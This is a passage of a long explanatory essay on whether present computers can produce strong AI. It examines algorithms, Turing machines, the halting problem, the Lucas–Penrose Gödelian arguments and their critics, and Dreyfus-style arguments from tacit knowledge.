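# Can Today's Computers Ever Produce Strong AI, or Is a Revolutionary Breakthrough Needed?

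## What does the argument claim, and what do "algorithmic" and "strong AI" mean?

Strong AI, which researchers now more often call artificial general intelligence or AGI, is a machine that matches human beings across the whole range of intellectual tasks. Philosophers and computer scientists have long disagreed about whether digital computers can produce it. One sceptical argument starts from what a computer is, and not from how well any particular system performs. It has four steps:

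1. Present computers only execute algorithms: finite lists of exact instructions that a person or a machine can carry out mechanically, step by step.
2. Intelligence is probably not algorithmic.
3. Better versions of these computers execute algorithms faster and do nothing else.
4. So strong AI needs a revolutionary breakthrough, and faster computers only travel more quickly in the wrong direction.

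A weaker version of the argument drops premise 2. Its supporters accept that some algorithm could produce intelligence, but think that present AI designs are the wrong algorithms. They may still believe a breakthrough is needed, but in the programs rather than the computers that run them.

Marks (2022), a computer science professor, comes close to stating the premises outright in *Why You Are Not — and Cannot Be — Computable*: "All computer programs are algorithms", and anything non-algorithmic is "beyond the reach of AI". In American Scientist's *Intelligence May Not Be Computable* (2019), Peter Denning and Ted Lewis also conclude that human intelligence is not computable, meaning that no algorithm could reproduce it. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, claim without qualification that AGI is impossible, because mathematics cannot adequately model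 the systems its builders would have to model.

Many people start from the opposite assumption. In *Computational Theory of Mind*, Colombo and Piccinini (2023) defend the view that thought is a kind of computation, though they admit it still has to accommodate consciousness and the way the brain works. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) treats the existence of generally intelligent algorithms as the natural presumption, unless someone finds a deeper reason against it. So each side wants the other to carry the burden of proof. Premise 1 is close to a definition, and premise 3 mostly follows from it. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on premise 2, and its conclusion can't be more certain than that premise.

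### Algorithms and Turing machines

Marks's example of an algorithm is a recipe for German chocolate cake. Logicians use a stricter definition, for which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions. The instructions must be exact and finite in number. Anyone who follows them without error must get the result in a finite number of steps. A person must be able to do the work, at least in principle, with only paper and pencil. The work must require no insight, intuition or ingenuity.

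A simple algorithm finds the largest number in a list. A clerk writes down the first number, then goes through the rest in order. Whenever the next number is larger than the one written down, the clerk crosses out the old number and writes the larger one. At the end of the list, the clerk has the right answer, even without knowing what the list is for.

The condition about insight covers only what the clerk has to bring to the job, and doesn't limit how clever the results can be. With an enormous amount of paper and time, a clerk could follow the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 and play the same moves without knowing anything about chess. It is therefore a mistake to conclude that intelligence is not algorithmic because it requires insight and algorithms don't.

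Marks also uses "algorithm" loosely, writing that chemical reactions "follow algorithms discovered by chemists". Brains run on chemical reactions, so this usage makes the brain look algorithmic too, which is the opposite of what Marks wants to show. Obeying a natural law is different from carrying out a list of instructions, and inferring one from the other requires further argument.

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, made the notion of a mechanical procedure exact. (The Entscheidungsproblem, or decision problem, asks for a mechanical test of whether a logical formula is provable.) A Turing machine has an endless tape of squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. At each step the current state and the symbol under the head fix what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state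 comes next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives a machine that adds two numbers. It codes each number as a row of 1s, one longer than the number itself, so that 2 is 111 and 1 is 11. These are all its rules:

| State | If the square holds 0 | If the square holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (does not arise) | write 0, move right, go to state 2 |
| 2 | write 1, move right, go to state 3 | move right, stay in state 2 |
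| 3 | move right, go to state 4 | move left, stay in state 3 |
| 4 | (does not arise) | write 0, move right, halt |

To add 2 and 1, the machine starts on the leftmost square of 111011. In state 1, it erases the first 1, leaving 011011. In state 2, it moves right and fills the gap, giving 011111. In state 3, it returns to the left end, and in state 4 it erases one more 1. The tape now holds 001111, and four 1s stand for the number 3.

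Turing showed that one Turing machine can do the work of all the others, a property now called universality. The universal machine's tape holds another machine's rule table, written in code, and a running record of that machine's tape and state. The universal machine finds the rule that fits the latest record, writes the next record, and repeats. Almost every modern computer is a physical version of this machine with finite memory. A phone can run any program that a supercomputer can, given enough memory and time. Giving a Turing machine extra tapes, or a choice of several next moves, doesn't enlarge the set of things it can compute.

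That supports premise 3, but only as a claim about what is possible in principle. In practice, speed and size limit what anyone can compute, since some computable functions would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply.

The Church–Turing thesis, named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, is the claim that a Turing machine can compute whatever a person can work out by following a mechanical procedure. Church's definition of computability was quite different from Turing's, but the two cover exactly the same functions. Nobody has since found a mechanical procedure for computing any other function. The thesis links an informal idea to a formal one, and Turing did not think that anyone could prove it. He remarked of a close relative of the thesis that "propaganda is more appropriate to it than proof".

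People on both sides read too much into the Church–Turing thesis, which is about a person following rules, not about what brains do. The philosopher John Searle once wrote that a computer's ability to simulate the brain follows "trivially" from the thesis, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it doesn't follow at all. That conclusion requires the physical Church–Turing thesis, the much stronger claim that a computer can simulate any physical process to any desired accuracy. Whether that claim is true is an open question. If it is true, some program could reproduce what a brain does, and premise 2 fails as a claim about abilities. If it is false, premise 2 still needs an argument, because the uncomputable physics might have nothing to do with thinking.

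### A question that no algorithm answers

Algorithms have limits. The standard example is the halting problem, which the logician Martin Davis formulated in the 1950s on the basis of Turing's results. The problem is to determine, for any program and its input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Every program does one or the other, so the question always has a definite answer, but that answer can be hard to find. For example, a program that looks for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops when it finds one, halts only if such a number exists.

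Suppose someone had written a checker that always gives the right answer. A programmer could then use it to build a second program, D, which takes the text of any program and runs the checker to find out whether that program halts when given its own text as input. If the checker's answer is yes, D goes into an endless loop. If the answer is no, D halts. Now suppose D is given its own text. If D halts, the checker's answer must have been yes, so D loops. If D loops, the answer must have been no, so D halts. Both cases are contradictory, so no such checker exists.

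This proves that computers cannot do everything, but it does not prove premise 2, which needs a comparison with people. Mind Matters (2019), the news site of Marks's own institute, reasonably argues that because nobody can test every possible program, the sceptic should find something that algorithms cannot do and show that humans can do it. Another Mind Matters essay (2019) suggests solving the halting problem. A mind that could do so would be a "halting oracle", which by definition no program could reproduce.

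The conditional is correct, but to meet its condition a person would have to be right about every program, including ones too long to read in a lifetime. People and programs can both settle many particular cases, but no one has come close to showing that a person could settle them all.

### Neural networks and language models

Premise 1 sounds least plausible when the computer is running a chatbot, because nobody wrote down rules for its replies. The builders of 1980s expert systems did write rules by hand. One such system was XCON, a 1980 program that recommended computer configurations for the Digital Equipment Corporation.

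A neural network learns its behaviour from examples. It consists of many simple units joined by connections, each with a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the total and passes the outcome on. The weights start out more or less random, so the output is useless until the network is trained. To train a network to recognise faces, engineers show it photographs together with the right names. An algorithm called backpropagation works out how a small change in each weight would affect the error in the network's answers, and the training program shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The program repeats this a huge number of times.

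A large language model, or LLM, is a neural network that developers train to predict text. The training needs no hand-written labels, since the next word of the text is the right answer. Nearly all LLMs use the transformer, a network design from 2017. When the model runs, it uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next piece, usually a word or part of a word. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. After this initial training, developers usually train the model further to follow instructions, reason through problems and act using software tools.

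All of this is arithmetic that the clerk with the pencil could in principle do, including the training. The randomness in choosing the next word normally comes from a pseudo-random number generator, which is also an algorithm. Premise 1 therefore holds for the most advanced chatbot as well as for a pocket calculator.

A system can run on an algorithm without being limited to rules that a programmer thought of. Marks says that computers "only do what they're programmed by humans to do", but humans wrote the training procedure and the code that runs a neural network, not the rules it learned. Often they can't find those rules afterwards. Denning and Lewis describe the product of training as a gigabyte-sized table of weights, with the explanation for any one answer spread across thousands of them.

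*Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) also separates the AI from its machine, describing the AI as a subject and computers as its "existential facilities". The distinction is fair, but premise 1 still applies, because the universal machine could reproduce whatever the network computes from the same inputs.

### Two senses of strong AI

"Strong AI" also has a second meaning, which causes much of the confusion in this debate. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) used it for the claim that a suitably programmed computer "really is a mind" and literally understands things. He used "weak AI" for the modest view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. Neither term describes how many tasks a machine can perform.

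In Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following rules for shuffling symbols. Searle stipulates that the answers are "absolutely indistinguishable" from those of native speakers, so he grants the man's ability and disputes only his understanding. Searle could therefore be right whether or not a computer can do the work of a lawyer or an engineer.

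Marks conflates ability with experience. Marks begins by asking whether AI will ever replace attorneys, physicians and design engineers, which is a question about ability, but then argues that software could describe the taste of a lemon or the pain of having a broken wrist set and never duplicate either. That may be true, but an attorney doesn't need to taste lemons to draft a contract, and Marks never shows that software without such experiences would lack a skill.

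Other definitions of strong AI change what the argument has to prove. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry*, includes more in general intelligence than reasoning and problem solving, and makes AGI depend heavily on whether an algorithm can set its own goals. Dembski, in *Artificial Intelligence’s Homunculus Problem*, defines strong AI as the view that human intelligence is the operation of an algorithm. On that definition, premise 2 restates the case against strong AI instead of supporting it. The capability sense gives the argument something to prove, and it is what most people are asking about when they ask if AGI is possible.

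### Three things "architecture" can mean

Sceptics often say that strong AI needs a new architecture. "Architecture" can mean the computing model, the hardware design or the AI design, and the argument changes with each meaning.

A machine's computing model is what it can compute in principle, regardless of what it is made from. Present computers share the Turing machine's model. If premise 2 is true in its strong form, that model has to change, and the breakthrough would be a device that does something no Turing machine can do or even approximate. Theorists have described such devices, but nobody has built one. One example is the accelerating Turing machine, which does each step in half the time of the step before and so completes infinitely many steps in a finite time.

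Most computers keep the processor and the memory apart and move data between them, a hardware design named after the mathematician John von Neumann. Critics sometimes blame this design for the failings of AI and recommend chips organised more like a brain. Such chips might be faster or use less power. But if they still carry out algorithms, an ordinary computer could run the same computations more slowly, because of universality, so the new chips don't help anyone who accepts premise 2.

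The AI design is the kind of program and training that runs on the hardware, such as a transformer trained on text. The weaker version of the argument is only about this design. Its supporters can accept the current computing model and chips, because they think only a better algorithm is missing, and existing computers could run it if they were fast enough and had enough memory.

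## Does Gödel's theorem show that human insight is not algorithmic?

The best-known argument that people can do something algorithms cannot is based on two theorems about the limits of formal proof, which the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose later concluded from them that a mathematician can recognise truths that no program could establish. If they were right, premise 2 would hold for at least one kind of thinking. Most logicians reject the argument, and we can identify the step that fails.

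### Gödel's two theorems

A formal system has an exact language, a set of axioms, and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. An algorithm must be able to tell which statements are axioms and whether each line of a proof follows the rules. A computer can therefore list everything provable in the system by going through all strings of symbols in order of length, checking whether each one is a correct proof, and printing the last line of those that are. Conversely, for any program that prints statements, there is a formal system whose theorems are those statements and their consequences. Limits on what can be proved in formal systems therefore also apply to what computers can prove.

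The standard formal system for whole numbers is Peano arithmetic, or PA. Its axioms cover counting, addition, multiplication and induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every whole number has it. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* gives both theorems in general form. The first is that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic has statements in its language that it can neither prove nor disprove. The second is that such a system cannot prove its own consistency.

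Gödel gave every string of symbols a code number, which turns statements about proofs into statements about numbers. For a system F, he could then write a sentence of arithmetic, G(F), that amounts to "F does not prove this sentence". Suppose F is consistent. If F proved G(F), it could also prove that G(F) has a proof, which contradicts G(F). So F does not prove G(F). That is what G(F) states, so G(F) is true.

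The second theorem follows because the reasoning in the last paragraph can be carried out within F. F therefore proves "if F is consistent, then G(F)". If F could also prove that it is consistent, it could prove G(F), which is impossible.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used the first theorem against the idea that a mind is a machine. His argument goes like this:

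1. Someone claims that a certain machine is equivalent to a mathematician's mind.
2. The machine has a fixed set of starting assumptions and types of operation, so the statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system F.
3. F is consistent and includes arithmetic, so the machine cannot produce G(F) as true.
4. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G(F) is true.
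5. The mathematician can therefore do something the machine can't, and is not equivalent to it.
6. The same goes for any other machine, so no machine is equivalent to the mind.

Lucas describes this as a game in which his opponent moves first. The opponent may improve the machine as often as he likes, but each new machine has its own Gödel sentence. Adding a random element doesn't help, because that element can only choose among steps the rules already allow.

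According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, a correct argument of this kind would mean that no machine can have the same cognitive abilities as a human being. Lucas's own claims are narrower. He grants that engineers could build a machine to simulate "any desired piece of mind-like behaviour", though no machine could simulate every piece, and he admits that the question on which machines fail is a niggling one. Most people would call a computer strong AI if it could do the work of an engineer or a lawyer and failed only on its own Gödel sentence. To count against strong AI in this sense, the argument would have to show that the missing insight also matters for other tasks.

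### The missing step

The argument fails at step 4. Gödel's reasoning shows that *if* F is consistent, then G(F) is true, and F can prove this conditional too. To conclude that G(F) is true, the mathematician must also know that F is consistent, and the argument doesn't show that it is. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960 against an earlier version of the argument. Lucas saw the problem too and conceded that "there is no absolute proof" of the machine's consistency.

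The gap is easy to overlook with a familiar system such as PA, since nearly every mathematician believes that PA is consistent. But Lucas's argument has to work against any machine anyone specifies. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, gives the example of PA with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers, added as an axiom. If the hypothesis is true, this system is consistent. If it is false, a long enough calculation will expose the failure, and PA can verify that calculation, so the system contradicts itself. Anyone who knew whether the system was consistent would therefore know whether the Riemann hypothesis was true, and in 2018 nobody did.

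The same construction works for the halting problem. For any program, we can add to PA the axiom "this program never halts". The result is consistent if the program never halts and inconsistent if it halts. Anyone who could judge the consistency of every formal system could therefore solve the halting problem, and would be the halting oracle described earlier. Koellner concludes that nobody can claim this ability at the start of the argument, because doing so assumes the conclusion. Lucas (2003), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a retrospect on the debate, grants that Turing's theorem would have been easier to prove and applies more directly to machines. Using it would also have made the gap in the argument easier to see.

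A defender of Lucas can reply that his opponent must guarantee that the machine is consistent, because an inconsistent machine would be a poor model of a mathematician. But then the mathematician knows that F is consistent only because someone said so. A machine given the same assurance as an extra premise can derive G(F) too.

Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and tried to close the gap by pointing to how mathematicians work. They break a proof into steps that any trained person can see to be right, rather than accepting a theorem on the authority of obscure rules. If trained people can check their methods this way, he reasoned, mathematicians should also be able to examine any algorithm behind those methods and see that it is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths. They could then use Gödel's theorem to find a truth that the algorithm can't establish.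 Penrose concluded that mathematicians do not use "a knowably sound algorithm" to find out what is true.

Koellner accepts that conclusion but denies that it rules out every algorithm. Human insight might still follow an algorithm that is unsound, or one that is sound but that no one can know to be sound. The openness of proofs does not settle the matter either, because the standards for checking a finished proof can be simple even if the process in the brain that finds the proof, or makes a step look obvious, is far too complicated for anyone to survey.

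### Adding the unprovable truth as an axiom

Peano arithmetic (PA) is a good test of whether people can step outside a system in a way that machines can't. Let Con(PA) be the statement of arithmetic that amounts to "PA never proves that 0 = 1". An inconsistent system proves everything, so PA is consistent if it never proves this one false equation. Con(PA) is therefore equivalent to the claim that a program searching through all of PA's proofs for one that ends in 0 = 1 will never halt.

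The second theorem implies that PA cannot prove Con(PA) if PA is consistent. A mathematician who trusts PA will still accept Con(PA), and can add it as an axiom to get a new system, PA₁. PA₁ proves Con(PA) in one line, but the second theorem applies to it too, so it cannot prove Con(PA₁). Adding Con(PA₁) as an axiom gives PA₂, which cannot prove Con(PA₂), and so on.

A short program can do all this without help. It writes out the consistency statement for the current system, adds it to the axioms and repeats. A single machine can then list everything provable in any system in the series. Lucas discusses such a machine, with a "Goedelizing operator", and correctly points out that it is still incomplete. The combined system has its own consistency statement, which a mind could take as the next axiom.

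Another program could do the same. To keep going, it needs names for the stages that come after the first infinite series, and then for the stages after an infinite series of such series. No single program can name all of these stages correctly. Lucas's argument requires that people can, and there is no evidence that they can. A person who kept going would eventually become unsure whether the next name made sense.

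At each stage, the mathematician accepts the new axiom because they trust the old ones, and a program can follow the same policy. Both the mathematician and the program that generates the series of systems can prove more than the last system in it.

Con(PA) can also be proved instead of assumed. Second-order arithmetic, a stronger system that covers sets of numbers as well as numbers, proves that PA is consistent. Third-order arithmetic does the same for second-order arithmetic, and so on up into set theory. A computer can produce these proofs as well as a person can, but in both cases, confidence in one system comes from assuming a stronger one.

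### Fallible people and fallible machines

Turing had answered an argument of this kind in 1950. He wrote that people often give wrong answers too, and that someone who finds a question a machine gets wrong has scored a "petty triumph" over that one machine, with "no question of triumphing simultaneously over all machines". Lucas replied that he was asking only whether minds and machines are the same, not whether minds are superior, and that one difference is enough to show that they aren't the same. This is a fair answer to the remark about triumphs, but Turing's point about human error is harder to dismiss.

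Gödel's theorems apply only to consistent systems. Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be machines, but inconsistent ones. Lucas answered that an inconsistent formal system proves every statement, while people are selective and withdraw something when they notice they have contradicted themselves. He thought people were "not so much inconsistent as fallible", and held that a fallible machine that corrected itself would still be subject to Gödel's theorems.

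That isn't true of every such machine. A program can answer the halting question by guessing. Given any other program, it first outputs "never halts", then runs the program and changes its answer if the program stops. Its final answer is correct for every program, but while the answer is still "never halts", nobody can tell whether it is final. This is not the kind of insight Lucas had in mind. But it shows that an algorithm able to revise its answers can eventually settle on truths that no consistent formal system can prove in full, and mathematicians revise their answers too.

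Penrose (1996), replying to nine critics of his second book on the subject, argued that mathematicians' errors don't matter because they are correctable and count as errors only against an ideal standard of proof. His argument is about what people can see in principle, and he asks how a computational being could strive for an ideal that lies beyond computation. Yet he also grants that it may "seem not unreasonable" for actual mathematicians to be entirely computational even if the ideal is not. This is a large concession for the question of strong AI, because a machine that matches human beings has to match real mathematicians, who make mistakes and have limited time and energy, rather than the ideal.

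The philosopher Tim Maudlin, one of the nine critics, went further and pointed out that everything a person says or writes in a lifetime is finite, so some program could produce all of it. Penrose objected that a table of stored answers would have to be exponentially large, and that somebody would first have to work out the right answers. He is right that such a table would explain nothing about intelligence. But the argument is then about which programs are practical, and Gödel's theorem has no bearing on that.

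Other critics applied the argument to the people who made it. Take the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas can't assert it without contradicting himself. This doesn't show that Lucas is a machine or lacks mathematical insight, so a similar blind spot in a machine doesn't show that the machine lacks insight. Penrose complained that such sentences are a travesty of his argument, which is about the methods mathematicians share, not one person's beliefs. His complaint is reasonable, but a whole community can have a blind spot too.

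### What Gödel himself concluded

Gödel was more careful than those who used his theorem. In a 1951 lecture, he argued only that either the human mind, even within pure mathematics, infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or there are problems about whole-number solutions of equations that no human mind could ever solve, or both.

Let K be everything an idealised mathematician could ever prove, and suppose that everything in K is true. If no machine produces exactly K, the first alternative holds. If some machine does, its output is consistent, so by the first incompleteness theorem it leaves out some truth. The mathematician can't prove that truth, because it isn't in K, and can't disprove it, because everything in K is true. So the second alternative holds.

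Gödel believed the first alternative but didn't think he could prove it. He allowed that the mind might be equivalent to a machine that "is unable to completely understand its own functioning". In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised the same possibility in reply to Lucas, suggesting that people may be machines and unable to find out which ones.

Later logicians made this precise. Koellner works in a formal system called EAT, which adds to Peano arithmetic a symbol for what the idealised mind can prove and another for truth. The assumptions are very generous to Lucas. The idealised mind knows every truth of basic logic, for instance, although most of these have more symbols than the observable universe has particles. Gödel's either-or conclusion is provable in EAT. William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson then established what EAT implies about three versions of the claim that the mind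 is a machine:

| Claim | Result in EAT | Proved by |
|---|---|---|
| Some machine has the same mathematical output as the idealised mind | Consistent | Reinhardt |
| The idealised mind knows that some machine does | Consistent | Carlson |
| There is a particular machine that the idealised mind knows to be its equal | Contradictory | Reinhardt |

It is consistent for the mind to know that it is a Turing machine without knowing which one, just as a person can know that somebody in a crowd has won a prize without knowing who. Lucas's reasoning refutes only the claim in the last row. His opponents need only the claim in the first row, which no argument from EAT's principles can refute.

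Penrose accepts that an unknowable algorithm is logically possible but finds it far-fetched. He argues that natural selection could hardly have given our ancestors an algorithm for advanced mathematics, since it would have been no use to them. He also argues that if engineers built such an algorithm, even by training neural networks, it could not be hidden from them, because they would know the procedure that produced it. The first objection works only against an algorithm that is specific to mathematics and never errs. Penrose thinks that evolution favoured a general capacity for understanding, but a general capacity for learning could have been just as useful, and could be an algorithm. Against the second objection, engineers can know a network's training procedure and every one of its weights without being able to show that everything it asserts is true.

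### Penrose's argument of 1994

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose offered a new argument meant to rule out any algorithm that people could come to know, even one that they couldn't independently prove to be sound. It asks a mathematician to consider a system F and to suppose "I am F", meaning that F captures every method of proof available to human beings. The mathematician then reasons as follows:

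1. I trust my methods of proof. So if I am F, F is sound.
2. Let F′ be F with the extra axiom "I am F". If I am F, this axiom is true, so F′ is sound as well.
3. It follows that G(F′) is true and that F′ cannot prove it.
4. But I have just derived G(F′) from the supposition that I am F. If I really am F, then F′, which is F together with that supposition, should be able to derive it too.
5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

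Step 1 improves on Lucas's argument because the mathematician no longer has to inspect F and find it consistent. F's soundness follows from the supposition and the mathematician's trust in their own reasoning. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, thought this much more interesting than the older argument and complained that other reviewers had ignored it.

Chalmers nevertheless objected to the assumption that we can be certain of our own soundness, because this certainty leads to contradiction even when no machine is involved. Take the sentence "I will never be certain of this sentence". If I became certain of it, I would be certain of something false. If I am sure that I am never certain of anything false, I can conclude that I will never be certain of the sentence. But that is what the sentence states, so I have just become certain of it. The contradiction arises for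 any reasoner who is certain of their own soundness, algorithmic or not, so a contradiction in Penrose's argument needn't count against algorithms.

Penrose answered by restricting the argument to statements of the form "this particular computation never halts". The restriction excludes Chalmers's troublesome sentence but allows G(F′). But the steps leading to G(F′) still use claims such as "I am F" and "F′ is sound", which are not of that form, and some rules have to govern those claims.

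Logicians have since tried to write those rules down. The argument must apply the notion of truth to sentences that themselves mention truth, and careless rules for doing so produce paradoxes like "this sentence is false". Koellner's *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018) uses a system called DTK that avoids them. In DTK, Penrose's argument is invalid, and neither of Gödel's two alternatives can be proved or refuted. Johannes Stern's *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* shows that no consistent theory allows a straightforward formal version of the argument. Stern does find a theory in which Penrose's general strategy succeeds, but only by relying on a feature he considers pathological. Corradini and Galvan (2021) dispute Koellner's diagnosis and defend the two steps he rejects, though they still find the argument partly inconclusive.

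Some of the opposition comes from people who don't think the mind is a computer. One was the logician Solomon Feferman, whose paper *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (1995) identified several technical errors in the book. Penrose accepted the corrections, changed later printings and maintained, plausibly, that his main argument didn't depend on them.

### What machine-made proofs add

Koellner gave PA with the Riemann hypothesis added as an example of a system that nobody could then judge. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the AI model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. So people now know, with the help of a program, that the system is consistent.

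This doesn't refute Lucas or Penrose. A proof in Lean is a proof in a formal system, and that system has a Gödel sentence like any other. Lucas accepted that machines could outdo people at proving theorems. Checking the proof also illustrates the second theorem. 科学网's *“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes two of the checking programs as having formal guarantees of their own correctness. Those guarantees are relative to set theory, so confidence in one system again came from assuming another.

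Machine-made proofs do undermine the practical suggestion that algorithms can't make mathematical discoveries, whether or not the programs understand mathematics. Penrose wrote in 1996 that sensitive enough questioning would usually expose a computer without genuine understanding, and he didn't believe that a computer-controlled robot could talk as fluently and intelligently as the fictional mathematical robot in his book. One could credit the insight behind the Riemann proof to Alpöge, who guided Claude for months. It is harder to credit a person with the insight behind the 377 results that OpenAI released in October 2026, since most of them came from a single prompt (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

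Penrose still holds his conclusion. In a conversation recorded in 2024, which the Foundational Questions Institute posted in November 2026 as *Are Quantum & Consciousness Connected?*, he explains why he believes that consciousness goes beyond computable physics and how the collapse of the quantum wave function might be involved. He has long said that he has other reasons to expect new physics in the brain. His case now depends on those reasons, because Gödel's theorem doesn't show that the brain needs uncomputable physics.

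## If nobody can write down the rules of thinking, can a computer follow them?

Another argument for premise 2 relies on everyday skills rather than a theorem. People recognise faces, ride bicycles and sense when a joke would be in bad taste, but nobody can write down the rules for doing these things. A computer needs exact instructions, so it seems that a computer can't do them.

### Know-how that nobody can state

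Ada Lovelace made an early version of this argument in the 1840s about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the Engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". Turing (1950) quoted her in his paper on whether machines can think. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that her remark fitted the machines she knew about and didn't rule out one that learns. He added that the Engine was universal, so with enough memory and speed it could have imitated a learning machine.

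Lovelace's remark is false of programs that learn if ordering a machine to do a task requires knowing how to do the task step by step. If ordering only requires knowing how to set the machine going, the remark is true but rules out very little.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi coined the term "tacit knowledge" for unstated know-how. Mind Matters quotes his best-known line, "we can know more than we can tell", and the law professor John Danaher's conclusion from it that many tasks rely on tacit knowledge that is "difficult to codify and automate".

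Denning's 2026 book *Turing's Mistake* centres on this question. According to the publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, he thinks computers can only process what someone has encoded, and tacit knowledge is hard to encode. A virtuoso violinist, for example, can't explain to a pupil how to play beautifully. Denning also points to Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in the 1980s to write down common sense as a list of facts. After forty years Cyc had 25 million entries, which still weren't enough to make expert systems perform like experts.

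Cyc is good evidence against writing common sense down by hand. But codifying a skill is different from automating it, and the argument depends on treating them as the same. Kurt Fenstermacher objected to this in a 2005 paper (abstract in Meta-Guide's *Can artificial intelligence generate tacit knowledge?*), arguing that a person's inability to state some knowledge doesn't imply that the knowledge has no formal representation.

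### Rules of conduct and laws of behaviour

Turing had already found the flaw in the reasoning. He agreed that nobody could write rules telling a person what to do in every conceivable situation. A rule can tell a driver to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but it doesn't cover a fault that turns both on together. Stopping is probably safest, but that may cause another difficulty, and so on without end.

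Some people conclude that human beings can't be machines. As Turing reconstructs their argument, anyone who lived by a complete set of rules would be a machine, but nobody has such a set. This is like arguing that a cat is not an animal because every dog is an animal and a cat is not a dog.

Turing thought the mistake came from confusing "rules of conduct" with "laws of behaviour". Rules of conduct are precepts such as "Stop if you see red lights", which a person can be conscious of and act on. Laws of behaviour are laws of nature as they apply to a human body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". Most cyclists can't say which way they turn the handlebars when they start to tip over, but they turn them the right way. They have no rule of conduct for this, but their nerves and muscles still obey laws of behaviour.

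A sceptic could repair the argument by claiming that people have no complete laws of behaviour either. That would be a good reason to deny that people are machines, but it is hard to see how anyone could know this. Turing had written a small program for the computer at Manchester that used only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the outputs to predict the result for a new number. The program followed exact rules, so an observer who failed to find them would have been wrong to conclude that there were none.

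This reply defeats the argument from missing rules, but it doesn't prove that a computer can do what people do. The laws that govern a brain might be uncomputable, or they might be computable but too complicated for anyone to model, as Landgrebe and Smith maintain. Turing admitted he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature".

### Learning to read a digit

Handwriting is a good test because nearly everyone can read digits, but nobody can say exactly how they do it. Any definition of a 7 will leave out some people's 7s and include other people's 1s. Programmers avoid this problem by training the computer on labelled examples instead of writing a definition.

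A toy version is small enough to work through by hand. Each picture is a three-by-three grid of squares, some of them inked. In a 1, the ink fills the middle column. In a 0, it fills every square except the one in the centre. The program has a weight for each square, starting at zero. To read a picture, it adds up the weights of the inked squares and answers "1" if the total is above zero and "0" otherwise. If it wrongly answers "0", the training procedure adds 1 to the weight of every inked square. If it wrongly answers "1", the procedure subtracts 1 from each of those weights.

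The program first sees a 1. The total is zero, so it answers "0", which is wrong, and the three weights in the middle column go up to 1. Next it sees a 0. The inked squares at the top and bottom of the middle column give a total of 2, so it answers "1", which is wrong again. The procedure subtracts 1 from every weight except the centre one. The weights are now:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
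| Top | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Centre | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Bottom | −1 | 0 | −1 |

With these weights the 1 scores 1 and the 0 scores −6, so the program reads both correctly. It can also read a 1 with the bottom square missing, which it has never seen. In effect it has learned, without anyone writing the rule, that ink in the centre suggests a 1 and ink at the sides suggests a 0.

A practical digit reader works on hundreds of squares and has many thousands of weights in several layers. Good ones misread fewer than one digit in a hundred on the standard test collection. No one can turn those weights into a rule that a person could learn and use, but the clerk with the pencil could still apply them. So an algorithm for reading digits exists, although nobody could have written it down from knowing how to read.

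Turing anticipated the question of how learning can change a machine's rules if those rules completely describe what it will do. He answered that the rules that change are "of a rather less pretentious kind" than the ones that stay fixed, and he compared the arrangement to the Constitution of the United States. In the toy example, the rules for adding up and for correcting mistakes stay fixed, and the nine weights change.

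People still had to supply the grid, the two possible answers and the correct label for each picture. The labels conveyed their tacit knowledge, because people can recognize a 1 or a 0 even if they can't explain how they tell them apart.

### How much of Dreyfus's case survives

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the most detailed case that skill can't be put into rules. Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, reconstruct it from his writings on chess. Chess has at least 10¹²⁰ possible games, too many for a program to search, so the program has to ignore pointless moves. Programmers hoped to copy the rules of thumb that good players use, such as not giving up a queen for a pawn. But these rules have exceptions, and knowing when to break them is part of being an expert. Dreyfus argued that beginners follow rules, while experts, after thousands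 of hours of practice, see what matters in the position in front of them. If he was right, experts can never write down their skill as a list of rules.

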